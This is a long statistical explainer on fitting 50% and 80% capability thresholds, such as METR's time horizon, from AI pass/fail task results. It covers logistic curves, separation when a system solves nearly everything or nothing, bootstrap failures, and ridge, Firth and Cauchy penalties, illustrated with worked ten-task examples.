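# Estimating AI capability thresholds from pass-fail task data when a system solves nearly everything or nearly nothing

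## How a capability threshold is fitted from passes and failures

A capability threshold is the task difficulty at which an AI system's chance of success equals a stated level, usually 50%. To estimate it, analysts give the system a suite of tasks, record each attempt as a success or a failure, and fit a curve that relates the chance of success to task difficulty. The best-known threshold of this kind is the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR introduced in March 2025. METR measures difficulty by human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. A system has a 50% time horizon of two hours if its fitted curve shows a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

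Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's chart of time horizons against release dates with helping to set off the campaign for a slowdown in AI development. They also point out that the height of each point on the chart is a statistical estimate that other analysts can criticise and improve, not a direct physical measurement.

A two-hour time horizon means that a system is expected to succeed on about 50% of tasks that take a person two hours. The two hours are the person's time, not the system's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% applies to tasks of a given length taken together, and the success rate on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three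 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The success curve

A probability cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line poorly describes how it changes with difficulty. Statisticians therefore use the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of success, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the chance of success. An even chance has a logit of 0. A chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of about 1.39. The logit grows without limit as p approaches 1 and falls without limit as p approaches 0.

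METR assumes that a system's logit falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Write t for human time, h for the 50% threshold and b for the slope, with natural logarithms throughout:

log(p/(1−p)) = b(log h − log t)

Solving for p gives the logistic success curve:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% threshold. Thresholds at other levels follow from the same line. For 80%, set the logit to log 4 and solve for t:

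log 4 = b(log h − log t)

log t = log h − (log 4)/b

t = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

The 80% threshold therefore depends on the slope as well as on h. The steeper the curve, the closer together the two thresholds are.

Each doubling of the human time t lowers the logit by b × log 2, or about 0.69b, which divides the odds of success by 2^b. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found 50% thresholds four to six times as long as 80% thresholds. Under the formula above, those ratios imply that the logit falls by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 per doubling. This is a shallow slope, since doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by only 1.7 to 2.

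### Finding the curve that fits

The results determine h and b through maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Let y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The analyst looks for the h and b that maximise the log-likelihood, a sum over all attempts:

Σ [ y log p + (1−y) log(1−p) ]

Each pass or failure adds to the total the natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave to that outcome. A confident wrong prediction therefore lowers the total much more than an uncertain one. If the curve gives the system a 99.9% chance of passing a task and the system fails, that result lowers the total by almost 7, whereas a 50% prediction would have lowered it by 0.7.

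Suppose a system attempts ten tasks once each, and the tasks take humans 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes. The system passes every task up to 32 minutes, fails at 64, passes at 128, and fails at 256 and 512. Maximum likelihood then gives a 50% threshold of about 92 minutes, an 80% threshold of about 43 minutes, and a slope of about 1.27 per doubling of human time (b is about 1.83).

| Human time (minutes) | Result | Fitted chance of success |
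|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | over 99.9% |
| 2 | pass | 99.9% |
| 4 | pass | 99.7% |
| 8 | pass | 99% |
| 16 | pass | 96% |
| 32 | pass | 87% |
| 64 | fail | 66% |
| 128 | pass | 35% |
| 256 | fail | 13% |
| 512 | fail | 4% |

Under this curve, the probability of these ten results is about 8%. Lowering the threshold to 32 minutes with the slope unchanged reduces that probability to about 2%, mainly because the pass at 128 minutes becomes much less likely. Raising the threshold to 256 minutes also reduces it to about 2%, this time because the failure at 64 minutes becomes much less likely.

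At the maximum, the fitted chances of passing add up to the number of passes, here seven, which provides a check on any fit of this kind. The two totals also match when each task is weighted by the logarithm of its human time. These two conditions determine the two unknowns.

Maximum likelihood gives a finite slope here because the results overlap, with a failure at 64 minutes and a pass at 128. If the system had also failed at 128 minutes, a cutoff between 32 and 64 minutes would have divided all the passes from all the failures. This pattern is called separation, and it leaves maximum likelihood without a finite slope estimate.

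### METR's procedure

METR does the same thing with more tasks and more attempts. Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks from three suites. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a few seconds each, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. The researchers wrote SWAA to measure early systems such as GPT-2, which fail almost all longer tasks.

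METR then paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task (the nth root of the product of n times). The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples, where one person may need three times as long as another. METR's researchers estimated the time themselves for tasks with no usable human attempt, so the human times on the horizontal axis of the fit also contain errors.

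Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, though METR's more recent description of its routine says six. Many tasks return a pass or fail, but some return a continuous score, which METR converts to a pass or fail using a cut-off for each task. The cut-off for HCAST tasks is the target score that the human participants had to reach, and for RE-Bench tasks it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

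Before fitting, METR reduces the weight of large task families, which are groups of similar tasks whose results tend to be correlated. A system that can build a three-by-three crossword can often build a five-by-five one, so the second success adds less information than a success on an unrelated task. Each task's weight is one over the square root of its family's size. In a family of nine, each task has a weight of one third, so the family counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

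With those weights, as METR set out in a 2026 note on its modelling choices, the quantity to maximise becomes

Σ w [ S log p + (1−S) log(1−p) ]

where S is the share of attempts that the system passed on a task and w is the task's weight. METR fits every system separately, with its own h and its own b. No system's results affect another's curve.

Because the fit uses every task, h can differ from the task length at which the raw success rate crosses one half. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of attempts on tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% threshold was 59 minutes. The system had passed nothing between two and four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down. The critique warns that the estimate rests on just 14 tasks in that range. That is a fair concern about precision, but the mismatch itself is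 normal for a two-parameter curve, which cannot fit each group of tasks separately.

Finally, METR plots each system's h on a logarithmic scale against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. In the 2025 paper, h ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, METR doesn't use release dates to fit the individual curves, so the method doesn't force the thresholds to grow exponentially.

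### The relation to test scoring

The statistics come from item response theory (IRT), a family of models used in educational testing to score tests whose questions differ in difficulty. IRT estimates each respondent's ability and each item's difficulty from a record of who answered which items correctly. It estimates them together because an item counts as hard if even able respondents tend to miss it, and respondents count as able if they get the hard items right. The resulting scale has no natural unit.

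The Rasch model is the simplest IRT model. It sets the logit of success equal to ability minus difficulty, so items differ only in difficulty and share one slope. In this model, a student with higher ability than another has better odds on every item, by the same factor each time. More complex IRT models let the slope vary from item to item, because some questions separate strong respondents from weak ones more sharply than others.

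METR's curve has the same logistic form, with the AI system as the respondent and the task as the item. Kwa and colleagues base a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, whereas IRT estimates difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures. They also fit a separate slope for each AI system, while IRT models usually have one for each item. If every system had the same slope, METR's curve would be a Rasch model with difficulties fixed in advance by the logarithm of human time.

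METR sets a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so the threshold comes out in minutes and hours, which anyone can interpret. METR can also fit a new system without refitting the old ones. But the curve treats any two tasks with the same human time as equally hard for an AI system, which can be far from true. For example, GPT-5 always passed a third of the two-hour tasks and always failed another third.

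### Why the extremes matter now

In the ten-task example, there are failures on both sides of a surprising pass, and the threshold falls within the range of the tasks. The most capable systems no longer produce data like that. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* analyzes how well an OpenAI system answers a suite of short-answer tasks without writing out its reasoning. The system had saturated ten of the benchmarks in the suite, which had few long tasks for it to fail. The fitted 50% threshold was 150 minutes. When the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks, with human times of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed a score of zero on all of them, the threshold fell to about 19 minutes. The assumption may well be reasonable, but it changed the estimate by a factor of eight without any new attempts by the system.

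METR's own suite has the same problem. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR acknowledged at the time that the latest systems failed relatively few of them. Weeks later, METR estimated a 50% threshold of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that the interval was so wide because the benchmark was nearly saturated, and declined to take the 12-hour estimate literally.

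On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. This is because no task in that suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so a system with a 16-hour threshold has less than one doubling of human time left in which to fail. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks that it expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks raise the upper limit of what METR can measure, but the problem will return when a system passes nearly all of them.

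## Checking whether the results can fix a threshold at all

An analyst can tell from a sorted list of passes and failures whether the results determine a threshold, before fitting a model. This matters most for systems that pass nearly all tasks or almost none, because statistical software will usually return an estimate even when the data don't support one.

### Separation and overlap

For this purpose it helps to write the logit as a straight line in doublings of human time:

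log(p/(1−p)) = a + c log₂ t

The intercept a is the logit on a one-minute task, and c is the change in the logit with each doubling of task length. When longer tasks are harder, c is negative, and the slope defined earlier is its absolute value. Such a line classifies a result correctly if it is above zero at a task the system passed or below zero at one it failed.

Complete separation means that some line classifies every result correctly. Quasi-complete separation means that no line does this, but some line gets no result wrong and equals exactly zero for at least one. All other data overlap, meaning that the line gets at least one result wrong whatever values a and c take, unless both are zero. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) recounts Albert and Anderson's 1984 proof that finite maximum likelihood estimates exist only under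 overlap.

If a line classifies every result correctly, doubling both a and c raises the fitted chance of success for every pass and lowers it for every failure, so the log-likelihood increases. Doubling again increases it further, so no finite pair of values is the best. Under quasi-complete separation, results where the line equals zero stay at 50% while the fit to all the others keeps improving. Under overlap, every line misclassifies at least one result, and the penalty for that mistake grows without limit as the line gets steeper, so repeated doubling eventually lowers the log-likelihood.

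When human time is the only predictor, overlap is easy to spot. The system must have passed at least one task that is longer than one it failed, and failed at least one that is longer than one it passed. The second condition nearly always holds if the system failed any tasks. In the ten-task example, the first condition holds only because the system failed a 64-minute task and passed a 128-minute one.

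Quasi-complete separation requires a pass and a failure at the same task length. Suppose the system passes every task shorter than 64 minutes, fails every longer one, and passes the 64-minute task on one of two attempts. The best curve is then a vertical step at exactly 64 minutes, and the log-likelihood levels off at 2 log ½, about −1.39. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) has a similar example in which the cut falls at age 25 and two people are exactly 25. When a system attempts each task several times, a single task with mixed results can produce this pattern.

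### Three patterns on the ten tasks

Suppose first that the system passes all ten tasks, which range from 1 minute to 512. This is complete separation, because a flat line far above zero classifies every task correctly. The intercept therefore grows without limit, and the curve approaches a constant 100%, which has no 50% point. Fixing the slope at 1.27 per doubling, the value fitted earlier, still gives no finite estimate, because raising the threshold always makes the ten passes more probable. Their joint probability is about 70% with a threshold of 1,024 minutes and 99% with a threshold of 8,192 minutes.

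If the system fails all ten tasks, the intercept goes to minus infinity and the curve is flat at 0%. The early systems METR tested would have come close to this without the few-second SWAA tasks. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the time horizon paper's main authors wrote that the error bars are "super wide" without SWAA. Doubts about the quality of those tasks did not worry the author, because whether GPT-2's time horizon is half a second or three seconds hardly matters for the long-run trend.

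A clean split, in which the system passes every task of up to 32 minutes and fails every task of 64 minutes or more, is more informative. The slope now increases without limit, as the table shows for curves with a 50% threshold of 45 minutes, the midpoint between 32 and 64 on a logarithmic scale.

| Slope per doubling | Probability of the ten results | 50% threshold (minutes) | 80% threshold (minutes) |
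|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 45 | 28 |
| 5 | 85% | 45 | 37 |
| 10 | 99% | 45 | 41 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 45 | 43 |

As the slope increases without limit, the curve approaches a vertical step, and the 50% and 80% thresholds converge. The step must fall between 32 and 64 minutes, but the results don't favour any point in that range. With a steep enough slope, a cutoff at either 35 or 60 minutes brings the probability of the observed results arbitrarily close to 100%. Software will tend to return about 45 minutes because of the path its algorithm takes.

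A clean split also does not show that the system goes from certain success to certain failure within one doubling of task length. METR's early results implied slopes of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. A system with a true slope of 0.6 and a true threshold of 45 minutes, attempting each of the ten tasks once, would produce a clean split about 26% of the time. More tasks make such a split, or separation, much less likely. Candès and Sur note that with a single predictor, which they assume is normally distributed, the chance of separation falls exponentially as the number of observations grows. A system whose threshold lies in the middle of METR's 228 tasks should therefore almost never produce separated results. When a system solves nearly every task, however, the number of failures matters more than the number of tasks.

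Psychophysics researchers fit the same kind of curve to people's detection of faint stimuli and have long encountered these patterns. *The four possible data scenarios*, a guide to the Palamedes Toolbox fitting software, attributes them to the data rather than the fitting. It attributes a step with one intermediate point to stimuli spaced too far apart or too few trials. The equivalent remedy here is to find tasks between 32 and 64 minutes long or to run more attempts. However, repeated attempts at the same tasks add less information than independent attempts would. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by one system at one task, the attempts all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

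### The threshold is a ratio

Overlap guarantees finite values of a and c, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible threshold. Setting the logit to zero gives

log₂ h = −a/c

In the original ten-task example, a is about 8.28 and c is about −1.27, so log₂ h is 6.52 and h is 92 minutes. Because c is in the denominator, a nearly flat curve makes log₂ h very large in magnitude, and a small change in c can switch log₂ h between positive and negative.

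Suppose a system passes seven of the ten tasks and fails those at 4, 32 and 128 minutes. The failures are spread so evenly that the logit falls by only 0.03 per doubling, and the curve stays near 70% across the range. The formula puts the 50% threshold at about 16 billion minutes, or 30,000 years. If the middle failure had come at 16 minutes instead of 32, c would be just above zero and the formula would give a threshold of two millionths of a second. The two sets of results have the same score and almost the same curve within the range of the tasks.

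The same thing can happen to a system near the ceiling. If it passes every task except the 8-minute one, the fitted chance of success rises with task length. The 50% point is then about 0.7 seconds, even though the system passed the 512-minute task.

The direction of the slope can be checked without fitting, because it is right only if the failed attempts have a higher average log human time than the passed ones. Nguyen and Fithian require the slope to be positive, meaning that success falls with length. But if the failed attempts have the lower average, this requirement pushes the fit towards a flat line, which again has no threshold.

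Flat curves also occur when the chosen measure of difficulty has little to do with success. METR reported in its January note that OpenAI found no correlation between a task's monetary value and a system's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A dollar threshold on that benchmark would be meaningless, however many jobs the system attempted. Nguyen and Fithian found that even in METR's own suite, difficulty for AI systems barely rises with human time between about 2 and 30 minutes. A suite containing only tasks in that range would have trouble fixing any threshold.

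### What separated data look like in software

The usual fitting algorithm adjusts a and c in steps and stops when the log-likelihood has almost stopped rising. Under separation the log-likelihood has no peak, so the estimates depend on when the algorithm stops. With ten passes out of ten and a start from zero, each step soon adds about 1 to the intercept. The intercept is 11 after ten steps, with a standard error of about 160, and 21 after twenty, with a standard error of about 24,000. The fitted chance of success is over 99.99% in both cases. *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which the estimates go to infinity while the log-likelihood levels off.

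Huge coefficients, huge standard errors and failure to converge are warning signs, but not reliable ones. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) demonstrates this with a survey about trips to a Texas lake, in which everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited it. The statistical language R returned a coefficient of 16 for the fee, with a standard error of 603 and no warning. The usual significance test gave a p-value of 0.98, so a careless analyst might have dropped the fee as irrelevant, even though paying it perfectly predicted a visit.

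They then fitted a related model that uses the logarithm of the probability instead of the logit. This time the coefficient was 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08, and the fitted chance that one fee-payer would visit was 80%. These results are all wrong, though they look plausible. R printed convergence warnings during the fit, but it doesn't store them with the results.

Statistical packages also handle the problem differently. R's standard routine warns if fitted probabilities reach 0 or 1 numerically. SAS's *The LOGSELECT Procedure* describes a check that begins after eight iterations and looks for very confident predictions combined with very large variances. It describes this check as "less foolproof" for quasi-complete separation than for complete separation. According to Rusch and colleagues, Stata responds to quasi-complete separation by removing the predictor and the observations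 responsible, then fits the rest. A success curve's only predictor is human time, so removing it makes it impossible to estimate a threshold.

A report of convergence does not rule out separation either. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) looked for separation in simulated trials where the algorithm had returned estimates as normal. With 30 or 60 participants and strongly predictive patient characteristics, it found separation in as many as 30% of trials or slightly more. Separation disappeared above 90 participants, but it can still occur in large samples when models have more predictors. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates from a dataset with 5.5 million observations and 37 predictors.

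### Resamples can fail when the full data do not

Analysts often measure uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and refits the curve to each. Because a resample can repeat some results and omit others, it can lose the few that provided the overlap. Kosmidis and Lunardon (2020), in *Empirical bias-reducing adjustments to estimating functions*, point out that this is always possible and that there is no easy way to know beforehand whether it will happen.

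In the original ten-task example, the overlap depends on the failure at 64 minutes and the pass at 128. A resample of ten tasks includes both only 41% of the time. The other 59% of resamples are separated, including nearly 3% that contain no failures.

Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2021), in *On resampling methods for model assessment in penalized and unpenalized logistic regression*, measured the effect in simulations with five predictors. In their worst case, with 50 observations, 18% of the full datasets and 36% of the bootstrap resamples were separated. With 100 observations, the figures were 3% and 11%. They limited the number of iterations and kept the result of the last one, but acknowledged that switching to a penalized method for the separated resamples would be more sophisticated.

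METR's bootstrap draws task families first, then tasks within them, then attempts. This preserves the correlation within families, but a resample can lose all of a strong system's failures at once. If the failures come from only three of 80 families, about 5% of resamples will include none of those families. METR fits around 300,000 curves to reproduce its full analysis, too many to inspect individually. Its code still includes a tiny penalty on the slope, which METR says has no practical effect. That is true when successes and failures overlap, but when a resample separates them cleanly, the penalty keeps the slope finite.

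Curves fitted to resamples can also slope the wrong way, with success rising as tasks get longer. In the example with failures at 4, 32 and 128 minutes, roughly four in ten resamples would give such a curve, because the failed tasks are barely longer on average than the passed ones. A narrow range of task lengths has the same effect in real data. METR's Thomas Kwa reported that when he restricted the 2025 suite to its 32 fully private tasks, which meant dropping SWAA and RE-Bench, the analysis script stopped with an error because the slope sometimes came out negative. When he suppressed the errors and extrapolated the 2024–2025 trend, the 80% interval for when a one-month time horizon would arrive ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

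### When one or two results carry the estimate

Data can overlap and still be close to separation. In *Measuring overlap in logistic regression*, Christmann and Rousseeuw proposed counting how many observations must be removed to produce separation, and found that the number is often quite small. In the original ten-task example, removing one observation is enough. If it is the pass at 128 minutes, a cutoff between 32 and 64 minutes classifies all the remaining tasks correctly, while removing the failure at 64 minutes instead puts the cutoff between 128 and 256.

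The surprising pass at 128 minutes also raises the threshold from between 32 and 64 minutes to 92 minutes. If the pass had come at 512 minutes, the threshold would be about 108 minutes, but the slope would halve to 0.61 and the 80% threshold would drop from 43 minutes to about 22. Pregibon warned in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* that maximum likelihood fits of this kind are "extremely sensitive" to outlying responses and to extreme values of the predictors, and an unexpected pass on the longest task combines the two.

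Even in the largest task suites, a few tasks can strongly affect the threshold. When METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6 using only tasks that aren't publicly available, its 50% threshold fell from just under 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from excluding RE-Bench, which supplies five of the 228 tasks. On four of those five, Opus 4.6 passed at least 86% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5 had passed no more than half. METR thought the scores looked legitimate. The four tasks had so much influence because the suite had too few other long tasks.

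### Checks to run before fitting

An analyst can run all but the fifth of these checks in a spreadsheet.

1. Count the passes and failures. If there are no failures, the results place the system beyond the suite's ceiling, and if there are no passes, below its floor. Neither case supports a point estimate.
2. Compare the longest passed task with the shortest failed one. If the longest pass is no longer than the shortest failure, the results are separated. Record the two human times as the limits of the threshold, and treat the slope as unknown.
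3. Compare the average log human time of failed and passed attempts, using the same weights as the fit. If the failures don't have the higher average, there is no meaningful threshold. If the averages are close, expect an unstable one.
4. Try every cutoff and count the results that each one misclassifies. The smallest count is the number of results holding the estimate in place. If it is one or two, refit without each of them, then without each task family that contributes failures, and see how far the threshold moves.
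5. If the model has predictors besides human time, use a program that tests for separation directly, such as the R packages detectseparation and divoRce. Sorting by task length is no longer enough.
6. Build the first three checks into the bootstrap and record how many resamples fail each one. Don't discard those resamples silently: the ones without failures represent the highest thresholds, so dropping them makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

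## What penalties and priors do to the estimate

When the results are separated, maximum likelihood has no finite answer. The usual remedy is to subtract from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows as the coefficients become extreme, then maximise the result. This is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis in which the penalty is minus the logarithm of a prior distribution and the estimate is the most probable value after seeing the data. The three common choices are a ridge penalty, Firth's penalty and the Cauchy prior. All three give finite estimates when passes and failures split cleanly, but none of them gives a meaningful threshold for a system that passes all ten tasks in the running example.

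### The ridge penalty

A ridge penalty is a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients. Analysts normally leave the intercept out of it, so for a success curve the quantity to maximise is

log-likelihood − λc²

where c is the change in the logit per doubling of human time and λ sets the strength. In Bayesian terms this is a normal prior on c, centred on zero, with variance 1/(2λ). The centre matters, because c = 0 means that task length has no effect on success.

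When the data split cleanly between 32 and 64 minutes, a penalty keeps the slope finite, because steepening the curve eventually improves the fit by less than it increases the penalty. The table gives the result for four penalty strengths.

| λ | Slope per doubling | 50% threshold (minutes) | 80% threshold (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 45 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 45 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 46 | 16 |
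| 10 | 0.32 | 65 | 3 |

The 50% threshold hardly moves until the penalty is very strong, because the results confine it to between 32 and 64 minutes. The 80% threshold also depends on the slope, which the results barely constrain, so the penalty strength λ determines its value.

If the system passes all ten tasks, the intercept a grows without limit, just as it does under maximum likelihood, because setting c to zero makes the penalty zero whatever the value of a. Because the intercept isn't penalized, the fitted chances of passing must still add up to the number of passes, and ten chances can add up to ten only if each is 100%.

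Penalizing the intercept as well gives finite coefficients but a worse answer. With task length in minutes, log₂ t is zero or positive for all ten tasks, so ten passes pull both a and c above zero. The fitted chance of success then rises with task length, and the curve crosses 50% below one minute. Recording task lengths in hours would also change the answer, because a would then describe a one-hour task. Even a penalty on the slope alone depends on units. The slope per natural-log unit is 1.44 times the slope per doubling, so the same λ penalizes it about twice as strongly.

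### Firth's penalty

David Firth proposed his penalty in 1993 to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood in small samples, where logistic coefficients tend to come out too large. The quantity to maximise is

log-likelihood + ½ log |I|

where I is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data pin down the coefficients, and |I| is its determinant. In Bayesian terms this is the Jeffreys prior.

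It is easiest to follow with no slope at all. Suppose a system attempts n tasks of equal length and passes k of them. The information is then the single number n p(1−p), so the penalty adds ½ log p + ½ log(1−p), plus a constant. That is exactly what half a pass and half a failure would add to the log-likelihood, and the estimate becomes

p = (k + ½)/(n + 1)

Eight passes in eight attempts give 8.5/9, or 94.4%, instead of 100%.

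When the curve has a slope, the method still adds imaginary results, but it spreads them over the tasks. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) shows that each real result is joined by an imaginary pass and an imaginary failure at the same task length, each with weight ½hᵢ, where hᵢ is the task's leverage, a measure of how strongly its result can pull the fitted curve. Leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so for a curve with an intercept and a slope, the imaginary results add up to one pass and one failure.

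That is enough to work out what happens when the system passes all ten tasks. Start by supposing that the fitted curve is flat. The leverage of a task with log₂ t = x is then

h = 1/10 + (x − 4.5)²/82.5

where 4.5 is the average of x and 82.5 is the sum of squared distances from it. Leverage runs from about 0.10 for the middle tasks to 0.35 for the shortest and longest, and the ten values add up to 2, as they should. They are also symmetric about the middle, so the imaginary failure, spread over the ten tasks, has the same average log length as the passes. Nothing in the augmented data links failure with length, which confirms the flat curve. Its height is the augmented pass rate, 11 passes out of 12, or 91.7%. Tilting the curve either way lowers the penalized log-likelihood.

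For a system that solves all ten tasks, the coefficients are finite, but the fitted curve is a flat line at 91.7%. It never crosses 50%, so the threshold doesn't exist. A system that fails all ten tasks has no threshold either, because its curve is a flat line at 8.3%.

The line is flat only because the ten log lengths are evenly spaced. Suppose the 512-minute task were replaced with one of 4,096 minutes, and the system passed that too. The long task would have much more leverage than any other and take a large share of the imaginary failure, so the curve would tilt down by about 0.1 per doubling. It would cross 50% at around a billion minutes, or nearly 2,000 years. If the outlying task were unusually short instead, the curve would tilt upwards. Software would report either estimate without a warning, even though the system has not failed any task and the tilt comes entirely from the spacing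 of the tasks.

When the slope is fixed in advance and only the system's ability is estimated, Firth's method gives a finite threshold even after a perfect score. Test scorers call this version Warm's estimator.

### What is known about Firth's method

Heinze and Schemper applied the method to separation in 2002. In extensive numerical studies, they found that its estimates stayed finite even when the data were separated, and were usually closer to zero than the maximum likelihood estimates where those existed. They conjectured that the estimates are always finite. Kosmidis and Firth proved this in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018), on the sole condition that no predictor is an exact combination of the others. As coefficients go to infinity, the fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1 for enough observations to drive the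 determinant to zero. Its logarithm then goes to minus infinity, so the penalty outweighs any gain in fit.

Their example resembles a capability measurement. They estimated the strength of basketball teams from 262 games early in the 2014–15 NBA season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. As in the Texas lake survey, R returned a huge coefficient with a huge standard error and no warning, while Firth's method gave the 76ers a finite strength with a usable standard error. Firth's method works here because the analysts needed to estimate only a team's strength, a single coefficient comparable to a system's ability, and not the point where a curve crosses 50%.

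Finite estimates also have a drawback that Kosmidis and Firth say researchers have largely overlooked. A fixed set of tasks can produce only a limited number of different results, so there is a most extreme estimate the method can return, and its confidence interval is finite. If the true value lies far enough beyond that interval, no result can produce an interval that contains it, whatever the nominal confidence level. This happens when an AI system's ability far exceeds the difficulty of the tasks.

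The method also pulls fitted probabilities towards 50%, because the imaginary results it adds are half passes and half failures. Puhr and colleagues give an example with 5 events among 100 people without a risk factor and 1 among 5 people with it. The observed rates are 5% and 20%, while Firth's method gives 5.44% and 25%, which overstates the overall rate by 11.6%. *Bring More Data!* explains that removing bias from the logit can't also remove it from the probability, because the probability is a curved function of the logit. The threshold has the same problem because it depends on the ratio of two coefficients, and the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased.

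Puhr and colleagues proposed two corrections, FLIC and FLAC. FLIC keeps Firth's slope and re-estimates the intercept by maximum likelihood, so that the average fitted chance equals the observed rate. FLAC refits the augmented data with an extra variable that marks which results are imaginary, which also restores the observed rate. In simulations with ten predictors and between 500 and 3,000 observations, Firth's method overstated the event rate by as much as 19%. Both corrections removed that error and made individual predictions more accurate. But separation occurred in at most 4 of every 1,000 simulated datasets, and the researchers left those out, so the simulations provide little evidence about separated data. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* covers separation in studies of rare diseases. The estimated risks there were off by roughly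 50% to 66%, and the two corrections reduced the error.

The corrections can matter for success curves. In the original ten-task example, where the system fails at 64 minutes and passes at 128, FLIC raises the estimated threshold from Firth's 91 minutes to about 105. When the system passes everything, however, both corrections make the intercept infinite again, because they require the average fitted chance of success to equal the observed pass rate of 100%.

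### The Cauchy prior

Both methods so far use no information about how large a coefficient is likely to be. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) proposes a default prior that adds a little. It is based on the assumption that a typical change in a predictor rarely moves the logit by more than 5, which is enough to raise a probability from 1% to 50%.

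Their recipe first rescales each numerical predictor to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It then gives every slope β a Cauchy prior with scale 2.5, which subtracts

log(1 + (β/2.5)²)

from the log-likelihood. The intercept gets a weaker Cauchy prior with scale 10. A Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, so it pulls moderate values towards zero but puts up little resistance to a large slope that the data clearly support. The scale of 2.5 has a familiar origin. In a model with only an intercept, half a pass and half a failure have nearly the same effect as a bell-shaped prior of that scale, with lighter tails than the Cauchy.

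One example from Gelman and colleagues has almost the same structure as a time-horizon fit. Researchers gave a toxin to twenty animals, five at each of four doses, and recorded which died. The maximum-likelihood slope for the rescaled dose was 10.2, with a standard error of 6.4. The Cauchy prior lowered the slope to 5.4 and the standard error to 2.2, and the fitted curve still passed close to the observed death rates. Gelman and colleagues took the large change as a sign that the data contained little information about the slope. They also compared priors on 45 public datasets, and the Cauchy family predicted held-out results better than the normal and Laplace priors in existing software.

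In the ten-task example, the standard deviation of log₂ t is about 3 doublings, so the prior's scale is 0.41 per doubling. Half of the prior probability is on slopes smaller than that. METR's early results implied slopes of 0.5 to 0.7, which are quite plausible under such a prior. But the scale depends on the task suite. If new tasks doubled the spread of log lengths, the prior's scale would halve, making steep slopes less probable even though the AI system had not changed.

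The next table compares the methods on the three patterns. Each cell gives the slope per doubling, then the 50% and 80% thresholds in minutes.

| Method | Fails at 64 minutes, passes at 128 | Clean split between 32 and 64 | Passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.27; 92; 43 | infinite; anywhere from 32 to 64 | no finite estimate |
| Ridge on the slope, λ = 1 | 0.72; 101; 26 | 0.92; 46; 16 | no finite estimate |
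| Firth | 0.65; 91; 20 | 0.97; 44; 16 | flat at 91.7% |
| Cauchy prior | 0.56; 112; 20 | 0.92; 45; 16 | flat at 99.2% |

With ten results, every method nearly halves the slope, even in the first column, where maximum likelihood works. The 50% thresholds in that column range from 91 to 112 minutes. Firth's threshold matches the maximum likelihood one partly by coincidence, because flattening the curve raises this system's threshold and the pull towards 50% brings it back down.

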